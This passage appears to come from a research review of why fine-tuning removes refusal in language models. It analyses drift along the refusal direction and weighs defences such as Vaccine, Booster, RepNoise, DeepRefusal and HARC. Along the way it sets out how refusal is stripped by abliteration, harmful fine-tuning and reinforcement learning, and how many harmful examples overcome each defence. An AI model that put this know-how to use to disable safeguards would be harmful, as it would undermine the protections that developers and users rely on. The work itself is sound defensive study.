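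| Test | Drift is the cause | Drift is a by-product | Drift is one route among several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the drift, with data and update size held equal | Refusal survives | Refusal disappears anyway | Refusal survives some kinds of training |
| Look for models that lost refusal with little drift | None exist | Some may exist | They exist for some kinds of training |

Restoring the original refusal direction is a weaker test of whether drift is the cause. Writing it back into the weights, as Chhabra and colleagues do, can make a model safer. But adding this direction makes even an intact model refuse harmless requests, so a successful repair doesn't show that drift caused the loss of refusal.

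To prevent drift, researchers usually add a penalty to the training loss that grows as activations move along the refusal direction. Such a penalty can also shrink the rest of the update. Suppose LoRA adds a rank-one matrix $ba^{\top}$ to a layer's weights. For an input $x$, this moves the layer's output by $b(a^{\top}x)$, and the displacement along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is

$$\delta = (\hat{r}^{\top}b)(a^{\top}x)$$

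Training can reduce a penalty of $\gamma\delta^2$ by changing either $a$ or $b$. The gradients are

$$\nabla_b = 2\gamma\delta\,(a^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}, \qquad \nabla_a = 2\gamma\delta\,(\hat{r}^{\top}b)\,x$$

Gradient descent on $b$ changes only the component of $b$ along $\hat{r}$, but gradient descent on $a$ shrinks $a^{\top}x$, which scales the whole movement, including the part perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. A penalised model may therefore stay safer simply because it has learned less.

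One control would be to penalise movement along a different direction. A random direction would be a weak control, because in 4,096 dimensions it typically captures less than 2% of the length of a movement, so penalising it would have little effect. A fairer choice would be a direction for an unrelated label, along which training moves the activations about as far as it does along the original direction. Another control would be to train without a penalty and stop when the update is as large as the one from penalised training.

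### Penalising movement along a safety direction

Du and colleagues found that penalising drift reduced harmful answers, and that stronger penalties reduced them further but also lowered task performance. Both effects could come from preserving the refusal signal or from limiting learning in general.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B with LoRA on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. Newly fitted probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 98% accuracy.

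The team's safety direction comes from responses, so it differs from the usual refusal direction. They paired each of 520 harmful requests with a stock refusal and with a compliant reply, then took the difference in means between the two sets at the end of the conversation. The penalty is the squared displacement along this direction, averaged over chosen layers. Runs with and without the penalty used the same data and training settings, but the team did not match the size of the weight updates.

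In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 brought the average displacement there close to zero, but displacement persisted in the later layers and harmful answers fell only to 18.7%. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 nearly removed this displacement, and harmful answers fell to 10.0%, the original rate. We would expect this if drift were the cause.

Two other runs fit less well. Penalising only layers 20 and 21 of the 3B model lowered harmful answers to 14.3%, even though the average displacement in layers 27 to 35 was nearly twice as large as without a penalty. That model's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test also fell, from 57.9% to 46.0%, so it may have become less capable overall. The other run is in the 7B model. Negative numbers in this table mean movement away from refusal.

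| Layers penalised in the 7B model | Displacement, layers 15–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layer 24 | Layers 25–27 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.08 | −15.06 | −19.30 | −103.97 | 25.3% |
| 15–19 | +0.05 | +0.56 | −2.66 | −104.35 | 11.3% |
| 15–23 | +0.003 | +0.03 | −5.90 | −47.26 | 19.3% |

The wider penalty left less displacement than the narrower one at every layer except 24, yet the model gave many more harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the larger displacement at layer 24, but displacement there was still less than a third of what it was without a penalty. Displacement along this direction therefore does not reliably predict how harmful the model becomes. Each setting used a single training seed, so chance may explain part of the difference.

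What the 7B model learned may matter more than how far it drifted. The training examples reason at length before answering. After unpenalised training, the model did the same on 60% of the harmful prompts, and 39.2% of those responses were harmful, compared with 4.2% of its other responses. With the penalty on layers 15 to 19, it reasoned at length on only 18% of the prompts. If each kind of response had stayed as harmful as before, the overall rate would have been

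$$0.18 \times 39.2\% + 0.82 \times 4.2\% \approx 10.5\%$$

The observed rate was 11.3%, so nearly all the improvement can be explained by the model picking up the reasoning habit less often, as it would if the penalty had limited learning.

The 3B model provides better evidence that the direction matters. With the final penalty, it reasoned at length on every harmful prompt, up from 46%, while the harmful share of those responses fell from 42% to 10%. Less learning does not easily explain that result. But the ablations vary the penalised layers and the penalty's strength, not its direction, so they can't show whether penalising another direction would have worked as well.

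Zhu and colleagues also report that responses became more harmful on prompts whose activations moved further from safety, with rank correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. But they define movement away from safety as negative, so a positive correlation with increased harm would mean the opposite. The correlations support their claim only if they subtracted the scores in the reverse of the order their definition gives.

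The same kind of training did not increase harmful answers in Qwen 2.5 14B or Gemma 3 4B, but the team measured displacement only in the two models that became less safe. Measuring it in the other two would help test the by-product hypothesis, which would gain support if they drifted just as far but kept refusing.

### A direction that points back towards earlier training

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose that later training tends to undo the most recent changes to a model. On their account, the large early phases of training establish strong patterns of behaviour, and safety training moves the model only a short way from them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can then move it back towards those patterns. They define a reversion direction in activation space that points towards the earlier behaviour, and compare it with the drift during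 fine-tuning.

The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and reached 0.65 by step 20, when about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along that direction. At all 24 combinations of run and step, the cosine exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed in a space with thousands of dimensions, but 0.65 is far above it.

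Poppi and Lukas then blocked movement along the reversion direction during training. By step 100, harmfulness was 8.5%, compared with 19.0% without the block, and task performance was only slightly worse. This is the most direct evidence that a particular kind of drift contributes to the loss of safety. The small change in task performance suggests that the block is less likely to have worked by preventing learning, although blocking an equally large movement in an unrelated direction would be a better test.

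With the intervention, the cosine between the final drift and the reversion direction fell from 0.65 to −0.21, so the model ended up slightly on the opposite side of its starting point. Some of the benefit could therefore come from moving the model further from its earlier behaviour than safety training had. Poppi and Lukas conclude that the direction helps cause early reversion in their experiments, but they don't claim it is the only safety direction. Because they define it by training history, their result doesn't show that rotating the usual refusal direction causes the same loss.

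### Direction and size in the weights

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tests whether the direction of a weight update matters apart from its size. It scores training examples by the updates they would cause, scaling those updates to remove differences in size and then comparing how far each points in a "danger" direction and in a "safety" direction. When Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned on examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, attack success ranged from 71.3% for the riskiest group of examples to 2.6% for the safest.

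Without the scaling, the scores no longer rank the groups correctly, which is good evidence that direction carries information beyond size. The danger direction alone gave a gap of 64.5 percentage points between the extreme groups, and the safety direction alone gave 20.9. Movement towards danger may therefore be more informative than movement away from safety. But the groups contain different training examples, so the comparison does not isolate drift as the cause.

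Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, applied random, size-matched controls to weight updates rather than to the refusal direction. They found the main directions of the weight differences between five pretrained models and their aligned versions. If these directions formed a safety subspace, they should matter for harmful training but not for training on maths.

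The team fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems, on harmful answers or on a mixture, and kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. For comparison, they used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, which retained about the same share of the update's squared length. The updates in the alignment subspace generally had a stronger effect on both maths and harm. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on the mixture, keeping half of the directions gave these results:

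| Part of the update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment subspace | 55% | 1.80 |
| Random subspace | 52% | 1.68 |

In the opposite test, removing the alignment subspace from the mixed update reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates and found more overlap between maths and harmful training than between harmful training and alignment. They conclude that constraining updates with such a subspace controls how much behaviour changes but not whether the change is harmful. The same could be true of a penalty on drift, so such a penalty needs a matched control.

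However, they go too far in concluding that safety is not linearly separable. Their weight subspaces contained between 1% and 99% of the available directions, so a single refusal direction could go undetected among many that serve other purposes. In activation space, they found that the highest-variance directions for maths prompts broadly overlapped with those for two sets of harmful prompts. But harmful and harmless prompts can share these directions and still be easy to separate along a lower-variance one, as many probes show.

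A result in *AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, seems to conflict with this. They define an alignment direction as the difference in weights between aligned and unaligned models, and find that moving the weights perpendicular to it quickly damages safety. But in a space with billions of weights, nearly every update is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The result may mean that movement along the alignment direction is unusually harmless, and it does not show which perpendicular changes remove refusal.

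### Refusal that returns without reversing the edit

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed refusal first and then checked whether ordinary fine-tuning restored it. They edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reduce or eliminate what the models wrote along the refusal direction. This lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%.

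They then trained all the weights on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The edited models' refusal rate rose to 61% on average, ranging from 45% to 86%. The same training raised the average in unedited models only from 90% to 94%. Reinforcement learning on other data left the edited models at 7%, but the datasets and settings differed too much to attribute the difference to the training method.

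To find out whether training had reversed the edit, the team measured how much of the weights' original strength along the refusal direction $d$ had returned:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}$$

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the original strength is fully restored. After training on OpenOrca, the average was 0.010 and the highest was 0.019. By another measure, which compares the whole update with the edit, no run reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. A model can evidently start refusing again without recovering its original weights.

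Glass and colleagues suggest that the models found other pathways and the original direction may no longer control refusal. They did not test this, and the recovery ratio can't establish it, because the strength of the weights doesn't determine the strength of the signal. Suppose $d^{\top}W$ originally has length 1 in a 10,000-dimensional input space, and the inputs for harmful and harmless prompts differ by a vector of length 1. If the two vectors point in unrelated directions, their dot product, which is the signal, is typically about 0.01. A new weight vector of length 0.01 would produce the same signal if it pointed exactly along the difference between the inputs.

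That is an extreme case, since the original weights were probably better aligned with useful inputs than chance would predict. But it shows that restoring 1% of the weight strength could restore much more than 1% of the refusal signal. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the refusal direction as along random directions. Ablating the refusal direction again in the recovered models would show whether they still used it.

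Lee and colleagues found a similar concentration when harmful fine-tuning removed refusal. The updates were 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along the refusal direction as along a random vector. Fine-tuning can therefore act on the refusal direction more than expected by chance both when refusal disappears and when it returns, so we can't predict which will happen from the concentration alone. In both cases, most of the update is in other directions.

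### Three ways to remove refusal

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of removing refusal from the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own answers for violating a safety policy, and editing the refusal direction out of the weights, often called abliteration. Both kinds of training used 64 harmful prompts. With all three methods, the resulting models scored about 4.5 to 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

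The researchers measured how much of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts remained along the original refusal direction. Abliteration removed almost all of it, while reinforcement learning preserved much more of it than supervised fine-tuning did. Restoring the original direction strongly repaired the abliterated models, partly repaired the reinforcement-learning models and had almost no effect on the models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

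The reinforcement-learning models are the clearest evidence that refusal can disappear while much of its original signal remains. They also rated harmful requests as policy violations about as strongly as the original models did. Adding an instruction to consider safety before answering lowered their harmfulness scores from almost 5 to 1.53 for the Qwen model and 2.56 for the Llama model. The same instruction barely affected the supervised models, whose scores fell from 4.54 to 4.29 and from 4.83 to 4.78.

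The supervised results are harder to interpret because that training also damaged unrelated abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, fell from 71.3% to 9.1% in Qwen and from 84.6% to 0.7% in Llama. The researchers did not compare methods that changed the models by the same amount, so the repair may have failed because of general damage. Lee and colleagues had more success with a Llama model they had fine-tuned on harmful answers. Their best attempt at steering restored refusal on 37% of harmful requests, whereas the original model refused 92%.

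### Which hypothesis fits best

The claim that drift always causes the loss of refusal is hard to reconcile with the reinforcement-learning models of Kabir and Tiganj. It also fails if drift means any rotation of the refusal direction, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a Mistral model still refused nearly every harmful request after its refusal direction had rotated by about 44 degrees. Defining drift as only movement away from the original refusal signal would make the claim consistent with the Mistral result, but not with the reinforcement-learning models.

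The by-product hypothesis fits the size-matched results of Ponkshe and colleagues. It also fits the finding that frozen probes kept working after large rotations, because the model's later layers might also keep working after such rotations. But if drift were only a by-product, blocking it should protect refusal only by limiting learning or by affecting safety in some other way. Limited learning is a less convincing explanation given the small loss of task performance that Poppi and Lukas report and the behaviour of Zhu and colleagues' 3B model.

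The evidence best fits the hypothesis that drift is one of several ways that fine-tuning removes refusal, but almost any mixture of results would fit that hypothesis. To test it, researchers would first need to predict which kinds of training remove refusal through drift. They could then apply the same block to harmful fine-tuning, benign fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with matched update sizes and a control direction. Kabir and Tiganj's evidence suggests that the block would help least against reinforcement learning.

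## Hardening the representations before fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service, or publishes a model's weights, has to prepare the model without knowing what data other people will train it on. Several methods therefore change alignment, the stage where the developer trains the model to refuse. The developer does the extra computation once, and every customer starts from the same hardened model. Some of these methods target fine-tuning and others target jailbreaks, but good results against jailbreaks may be little evidence that a method withstands fine-tuning.

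### Training against the worst small perturbation

Huang, Hu and Liu built Vaccine on their conjecture that embedding drift breaks safety training. If later fine-tuning is going to move the activations, the developer can move them on purpose during alignment and train the model to give safe answers anyway. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon)$$

where $w$ is the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the alignment loss, which is low when the model answers harmful requests safely. The perturbation $\epsilon$ consists of one vector $\epsilon_l$ for each layer, added to that layer's output, and $\rho$ limits the combined length of all the vectors.

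The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at layer $l$. For small perturbations,

$$\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon)\approx\mathcal{L}(w,0)+\sum_l \epsilon_l^{\top}g_l$$

The sum is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient, which gives

$$\epsilon_l^{*}=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|(g_1,\dots,g_L)\|}$$

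with the gradients of all $L$ layers joined into one long vector in the denominator. Suppose a model has two layers, with gradients of length 0.03 and 0.04. The joined gradient has length 0.05, so with $\rho = 2$ the perturbations have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, and the loss rises by about 0.1. The layer with more influence on the loss gets the larger push.

The outer problem is to find weights that withstand this push. Each training step has four parts:

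1. Run a batch of harmful requests with safe answers through the model and compute $g_l$ at every layer.
2. Calculate the perturbations from these gradients.
3. Run the same batch again, adding each perturbation to its layer's output.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss from the second run.

The second run roughly doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama 2 7B. To first order, the worst perturbation adds $\rho$ times the length of the joined gradient to the loss, so Vaccine in effect favours weights whose alignment loss changes little when the activations are perturbed.

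Huang and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B with Vaccine, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 sentiment examples mixed with harmful answers. With 5% harmful data, it gave unsafe answers 42.8% of the time, compared with 52.6% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 20%, its advantage shrank to 3.4 percentage points. Much of the advantage at 5% doesn't come from resistance to harmful examples, because the Vaccine model was already 6.2 percentage points safer after fine-tuning on data with no harmful answers. Its average accuracy on the sentiment task was one point lower than the ordinary model's.

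As a control, the team replaced the worst-case perturbation with random noise. At one noise level, 56.0% of answers were unsafe and task accuracy fell to 73.8%. With the worst-case perturbation at $\rho = 2$, 49.0% of answers were unsafe and task accuracy was 93.6%. The benefit therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation and is not explained by training under disturbance alone.

Vaccine protects only against limited shifts in the representations, and longer or harsher fine-tuning can cause larger ones. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, fine-tuned a Vaccine-treated Llama 2 on purely harmful data. With 1,000 examples and a low learning rate, its average harmfulness score was 0.28, compared with 0.47 for the untreated model. With 10,000 examples, or twice the learning rate, Vaccine made almost no difference.

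### Adding a simulated harmful update

Vaccine uses only harmful requests with safe answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also used harmful answers, to simulate the attack itself. If $f(w)$ is the alignment loss and $h(w)$ is the loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is how much one harmful training step of size $\alpha$ would lower the harmful loss. For a small step it is about $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, so the method favors weights at which harmful examples produce only a small gradient. Booster perturbs the weights rather than the activations, which Vaccine perturbs.

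The *Booster* experiments compared several defences on Llama 2 7B under the same attack, again with 1,000 sentiment examples. The table gives the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

| Alignment method | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.3% | 21.9% | 33.7% | 61.7% |
| Vaccine | 1.3% | 12.1% | 28.3% | 55.2% |
| Representation noising | 1.2% | 20.7% | 32.1% | 55.5% |
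| Booster | 1.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 25.5% |

Booster was clearly the best of these methods, but it also became less effective with more fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, a model trained with Booster gave unsafe answers 50.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a model given ordinary safety training.

Huang and colleagues also tried Vaccine and Booster together, using fewer alignment examples. Across five fine-tuning set sizes, the combination gave unsafe answers 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for Booster alone and 62.1% for Vaccine alone.

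VaccineBooster, from Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, is a newer version of this combination. Each training step first computes the gradient on harmful answers, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and restores the weights. It then runs the safe examples with Vaccine's perturbation and computes their gradient. The final update uses

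$$g_{\text{safe}}+\lambda\,(g_{\text{harmful}}-\tilde{g}_{\text{harmful}})$$

where $\tilde{g}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the harmful gradient after the trial step. VaccineBooster also scales the perturbation differently, giving every layer a vector of length $\rho$. In the two-layer example, both perturbations would have length 2. Across the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, the combined length is about $5.7\rho$, so the same value of $\rho$ means a much stronger disturbance than in Vaccine.

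Akram and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B with the combined method and with each part alone, then fine-tuned all three models on 500 harmful examples. Before the harmful fine-tuning, every model refused all ten test prompts. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's content classifier, and a lower score means safer output.

| Alignment method | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
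| VaccineBooster | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, repeat run | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |
| Vaccine part only | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster part only | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |

The team suggests that perturbing activations makes the content of answers safer, while the Booster term preserves explicit refusals. The moderation scores give some support to the claim about content, and they fell further, to 0.221, when the team doubled $\rho$. The refusal counts can't support the claim about the Booster term, because an identical repeat run changed the count by two, and the team reports that the difference between two and five refusals is not statistically significant.

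The experiment did not include a model with ordinary safety training for comparison. This is a serious gap because VaccineBooster used $\lambda = 0.001$, while *Booster* used $\lambda = 5$ and found that even 0.1 gave much weaker protection. The "Booster part only" model may therefore be close to one with ordinary safety training, and if so, the model with the least defence refused most often. VaccineBooster has not yet been shown to resist fine-tuning better than either of its parts.

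### Removing information about harmful content

Representation noising, or RepNoise, takes nearly the opposite approach. Vaccine tries to keep safe answers stable, whereas Rosati and colleagues try to leave harmful fine-tuning with little to build on. They assume that the attacker already has the weights, so the developer can't intervene during the attack. The training loss is

$$\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

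The first term is the usual loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. It is computed at each layer with maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of samples. The last term is the loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign so that training makes those answers less likely.

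If every harmful text produced activations from the same Gaussian distribution, the activations would contain no information about which text the model had read. Matching a whole batch of activations to noise doesn't guarantee this, because a batch can look Gaussian overall even if each text still has its own distinctive vector. Whether the information is gone therefore has to be tested.

The tests suggest that RepNoise removed some of the information about harmfulness from the model's representations. Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless inputs less accurately after RepNoise than before, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore the lost accuracy. However, the two classes remained separable along one of the two main directions of variation in the last layer. The partial loss would also weaken the signal for a monitor that detects harmfulness from the activations.

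RepNoise protected well against the original attacks. The team fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. Harmfulness scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model and from 0.08 to 0.13 with RepNoise. Without the noise term, the defence gave some protection against the weakest attack (0.26) but failed against the others (0.64 to 0.77). The RepNoise model lost about one point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and learned harmless tasks as well as the undefended model.

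When the researchers froze roughly the first ten layers while applying RepNoise, the finished model had no resistance to the attacks. Freezing layers 20 to 31 hardly mattered, leaving the score at 0.13 under a 10,000-example attack. But freezing only the last layer, which is included in that range, raised the score to 0.67, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The defence may be sensitive to training details that the comparison does not capture.

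The attacks also used the same dataset as the defence. RepNoise still worked when Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm from the defence and used them for the attack, but it could fail against the HEx-PHI questions, which come from a different source. Higher learning rates and more data could also defeat it.

RepNoise did less well in later tests. In the *Booster* comparison, it barely improved on ordinary safety training, although the default attack contained only about 100 harmful examples. On Qwen2 7B it did worse than ordinary safety training, with 33.9% unsafe answers compared with 25.5%. Huang and colleagues applied RepNoise through LoRA to a pretrained model and then fine-tuned on the mixed data for 20 epochs, so their result doesn't directly contradict the original one, but it suggests that the protection depends on how the developer applies RepNoise.

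Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. They found that a defence designed for one phase rarely works against attacks from another, and that its success depends on the model's architecture and how it was aligned beforehand.

### Refusing without the usual direction

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. The team first estimates that direction, $\hat{r}$, with Arditi and colleagues' method and keeps it fixed. During training, the activation $h$ at layer $l$ and token $t$ becomes

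$$h'=h-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches that each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Both must be 1 for the ablation to happen, so at the chosen setting of $p = 0.5$ it affects about a quarter of the layer and token combinations. The model has to produce a refusal despite these gaps. In some training examples, the answer also starts with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, and the model has to switch to a refusal partway through.

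In Llama 3 8B, ablating the refusal direction produced an attack success rate of 92.5% before this training and 0.2% after it. In Llama 2 7B, the rate fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%. After the training, disguising harmful requests as code almost never worked on Llama 3 but still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B.

Raising the ablation probability $p$ made Llama 3 more resistant to attacks that ablate the direction, but it also made the model refuse more borderline harmless prompts. The attack succeeded 73.5% of the time at $p = 0.3$ and never at $p = 1$. The model refused 28.5% of the borderline prompts at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$.

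DeepRefusal doesn't require the model to develop a second refusal direction. Because it ablates the original direction at random, that direction is often still available, and later layers can write it back after an earlier layer has lost it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to force the model to use new directions. In engineering, a "fail-closed" system is one that denies access when a part breaks.

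Their training runs for ten rounds. In each round, they use Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and add it to the ones from earlier rounds. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, they then replace every activation on harmful prompts with

$$h'=h-Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$$

and train the model to refuse without any of those directions. On harmless prompts they leave the activations alone and penalise departures from the original model's predictions.

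Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, fail-closed alignment had an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal. Latent adversarial training, which trains the model under harmful perturbations of its activations, had a rate of 2.1%, but the difference from fail-closed alignment was not quite statistically significant. The fail-closed models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 77.6% for the models given latent adversarial training.

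To check whether refusal persisted, Coalson and Hong ablated the ten directions cumulatively in Llama 3 8B. Attack success rose only from 0% to 1%. It rose to 97% in a version trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round. Removing all the earlier directions during training therefore made refusal robust to their ablation.

This is good evidence of redundancy, but not of ten separate refusal mechanisms. Only three of the directions could push compliance below 10% when added individually to harmless prompts. The last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts, and the researchers suggest that the model may by then have encoded refusal nonlinearly. The ablation test also closely resembles the training, so it can't show how the model would respond to a kind of damage it wasn't trained to withstand.

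Ablation removes directions that someone has already identified, while the gradient updates in harmful fine-tuning can change whatever still makes the model refuse, including mechanisms no one has found. Xie and colleagues explicitly leave fine-tuning attacks outside the scope of DeepRefusal, and the main experiments on fail-closed alignment cover only jailbreaks and ablation, so neither set of results is evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

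### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) addresses the gap between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues had found that some jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal and leave the other active. They reasoned that if the two signals always appeared together, an attacker would have to suppress both.

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the activation at a later template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the coupling loss is

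$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. It reaches zero when both cosines are at least 0.5. For a harmless prompt the loss is $\max(0,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,p_{\text{ref}})$, which discourages both signals. HARC applies similar terms to the first 32 tokens of the response, because harm that the model misses in the prompt can become visible in the answer. It also trains on written refusals and penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless text.

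Each term in the coupling loss concerns one direction, so the loss only rewards the model for activating both on the same prompts and does not require harmfulness to cause refusal. The team re-estimates the directions every 200 steps, and the two directions did become much more closely aligned in the trained layers of Llama 3.1 8B (layers 25 to 28).

HARC reduced the average harmfulness of Llama's answers to four kinds of jailbreak from 0.430 to 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. For code-based attacks, harmfulness fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. These attacks barely activate either direction, so the coupling loss has little to amplify.

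Chua and colleagues designed HARC for attackers who can only write prompts, but they also tested fine-tuning attacks on the defended Llama. After about 160 harmful examples, it was as vulnerable as the original model. A model with ordinary refusal training lost its protection after about the same number. Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to redirect its activations on harmful text at two layers, remained partially effective until about 400 examples.

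The team's explanation is that HARC changes only a small part of the activation space, which preserves the model's abilities but gives an attacker little to undo. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that difference, since the defences also differ in their losses and training data. RepBend, which changes activations across all layers, seemed to resist the attack completely, but it already refused 87.8% of harmless XSTest prompts before the attack.

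## Holding the representations in place during fine-tuning

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can protect the model during training as well as beforehand. The customer supplies the training examples, but the provider chooses the loss, decides which weights may change and can add its own data. Several defences use this control to limit how far training moves the refusal signal, or to preserve the model's refusals. They don't protect the model once someone else has the weights, because that person can train without the constraint.

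### Penalising movement along the refusal direction

Du and colleagues designed ProCon (short for projection constraint) to test their idea that rotation of the refusal direction helps cause the loss of refusal. Before training, they estimate the refusal direction $r^{(l)}$ at every layer $l$ of the original model and scale it to length one. They then run each training example through that model. If $x_j^{(l)}$ is the activation at response token $j$, its projection is

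$$z_j^{(l)} = r^{(l)\top}x_j^{(l)}$$

They record this number as the reference $z_{j,0}^{(l)}$ and compute it again at each training step $t$. Because $r^{(l)}$ stays fixed, the change in projection is

$$\delta_{j,t}^{(l)} = z_{j,t}^{(l)} - z_{j,0}^{(l)} = r^{(l)\top}\big(x_{j,t}^{(l)} - x_{j,0}^{(l)}\big)$$

Movement perpendicular to the refusal direction contributes nothing to $\delta$, so the model remains free to learn in all other directions. The penalty $P_t$ adds up the size of the change over all layers and response tokens, and averages the total over the $N$ training examples:

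$$P_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{examples}}\;\sum_{l,\,j}\big|\delta_{j,t}^{(l)}\big|$$

The full loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha P_t$$

If a token's projection at one layer falls from 3.0 to 2.2, that layer adds 0.8 to the penalty and, with $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.08 to the loss. The gradient that moves the activation back along $r^{(l)}$ is the same size however small the change is, whereas the gradient of the squared penalty that Zhu and colleagues used shrinks with the change.

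ProCon constrains where the training tokens lie along the original refusal direction, but it doesn't directly fix the direction. In benign fine-tuning, those tokens come from harmless answers, while the direction is computed from the last prompt token, which the sum leaves out. Protection therefore depends on the constraint carrying over to other tokens and to harmful prompts. Plots by Du and colleagues show that it does to some extent, since the re-estimated direction stays closer to the original with ProCon than without it, especially in the deeper layers.

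Keeping the refusal direction fixed avoids having to re-estimate it during training. When Xie and colleagues tried updating the direction while training DeepRefusal, the estimates were unstable and often failed the tests of adding and ablating the direction, so they kept the original one. But a fixed reference also resists harmless rotation, such as the 44-degree rotation of Mistral's direction while supervised replay was making the model safer.

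### The strong early phase and the safety examples

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training, the models learned the task as well as they did without a penalty. Values of 1 or 2 made the models safer but lowered task accuracy. The direction rotates fastest at the start of training, so Du and colleagues tried using the strong penalty only at the beginning. They first trained the Llama models with it for about four extra epochs, and Qwen2 for about sixteen, then removed it and trained for the usual ten.

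When they also added 1,000 safety examples to the 16,659 ordinary ones, the early phase needed only half as many epochs. The table gives the average attack success rate over six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. In the column with harmful data, the training set also included 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. SWAT is an earlier method from the same group that first trains the parts of the model that can change with the least damage to safety.

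| Training | Llama 2 7B, benign data | Llama 2 7B, with harmful data | Llama 3 8B, benign data | Qwen2 7B, benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.12% | 6.12% | 5.73% | 18.91% |
| No defence | 61.18% | 67.06% | 71.30% | 69.09% |
| Safety data only | 35.27% | 46.43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Constant penalty | 28.82% | 55.97% | 62.70% | 36.27% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.49% | 39.82% | 37.88% | 33.52% |
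| Constant penalty and safety data | 17.00% | 21.55% | 12.49% | 21.15% |
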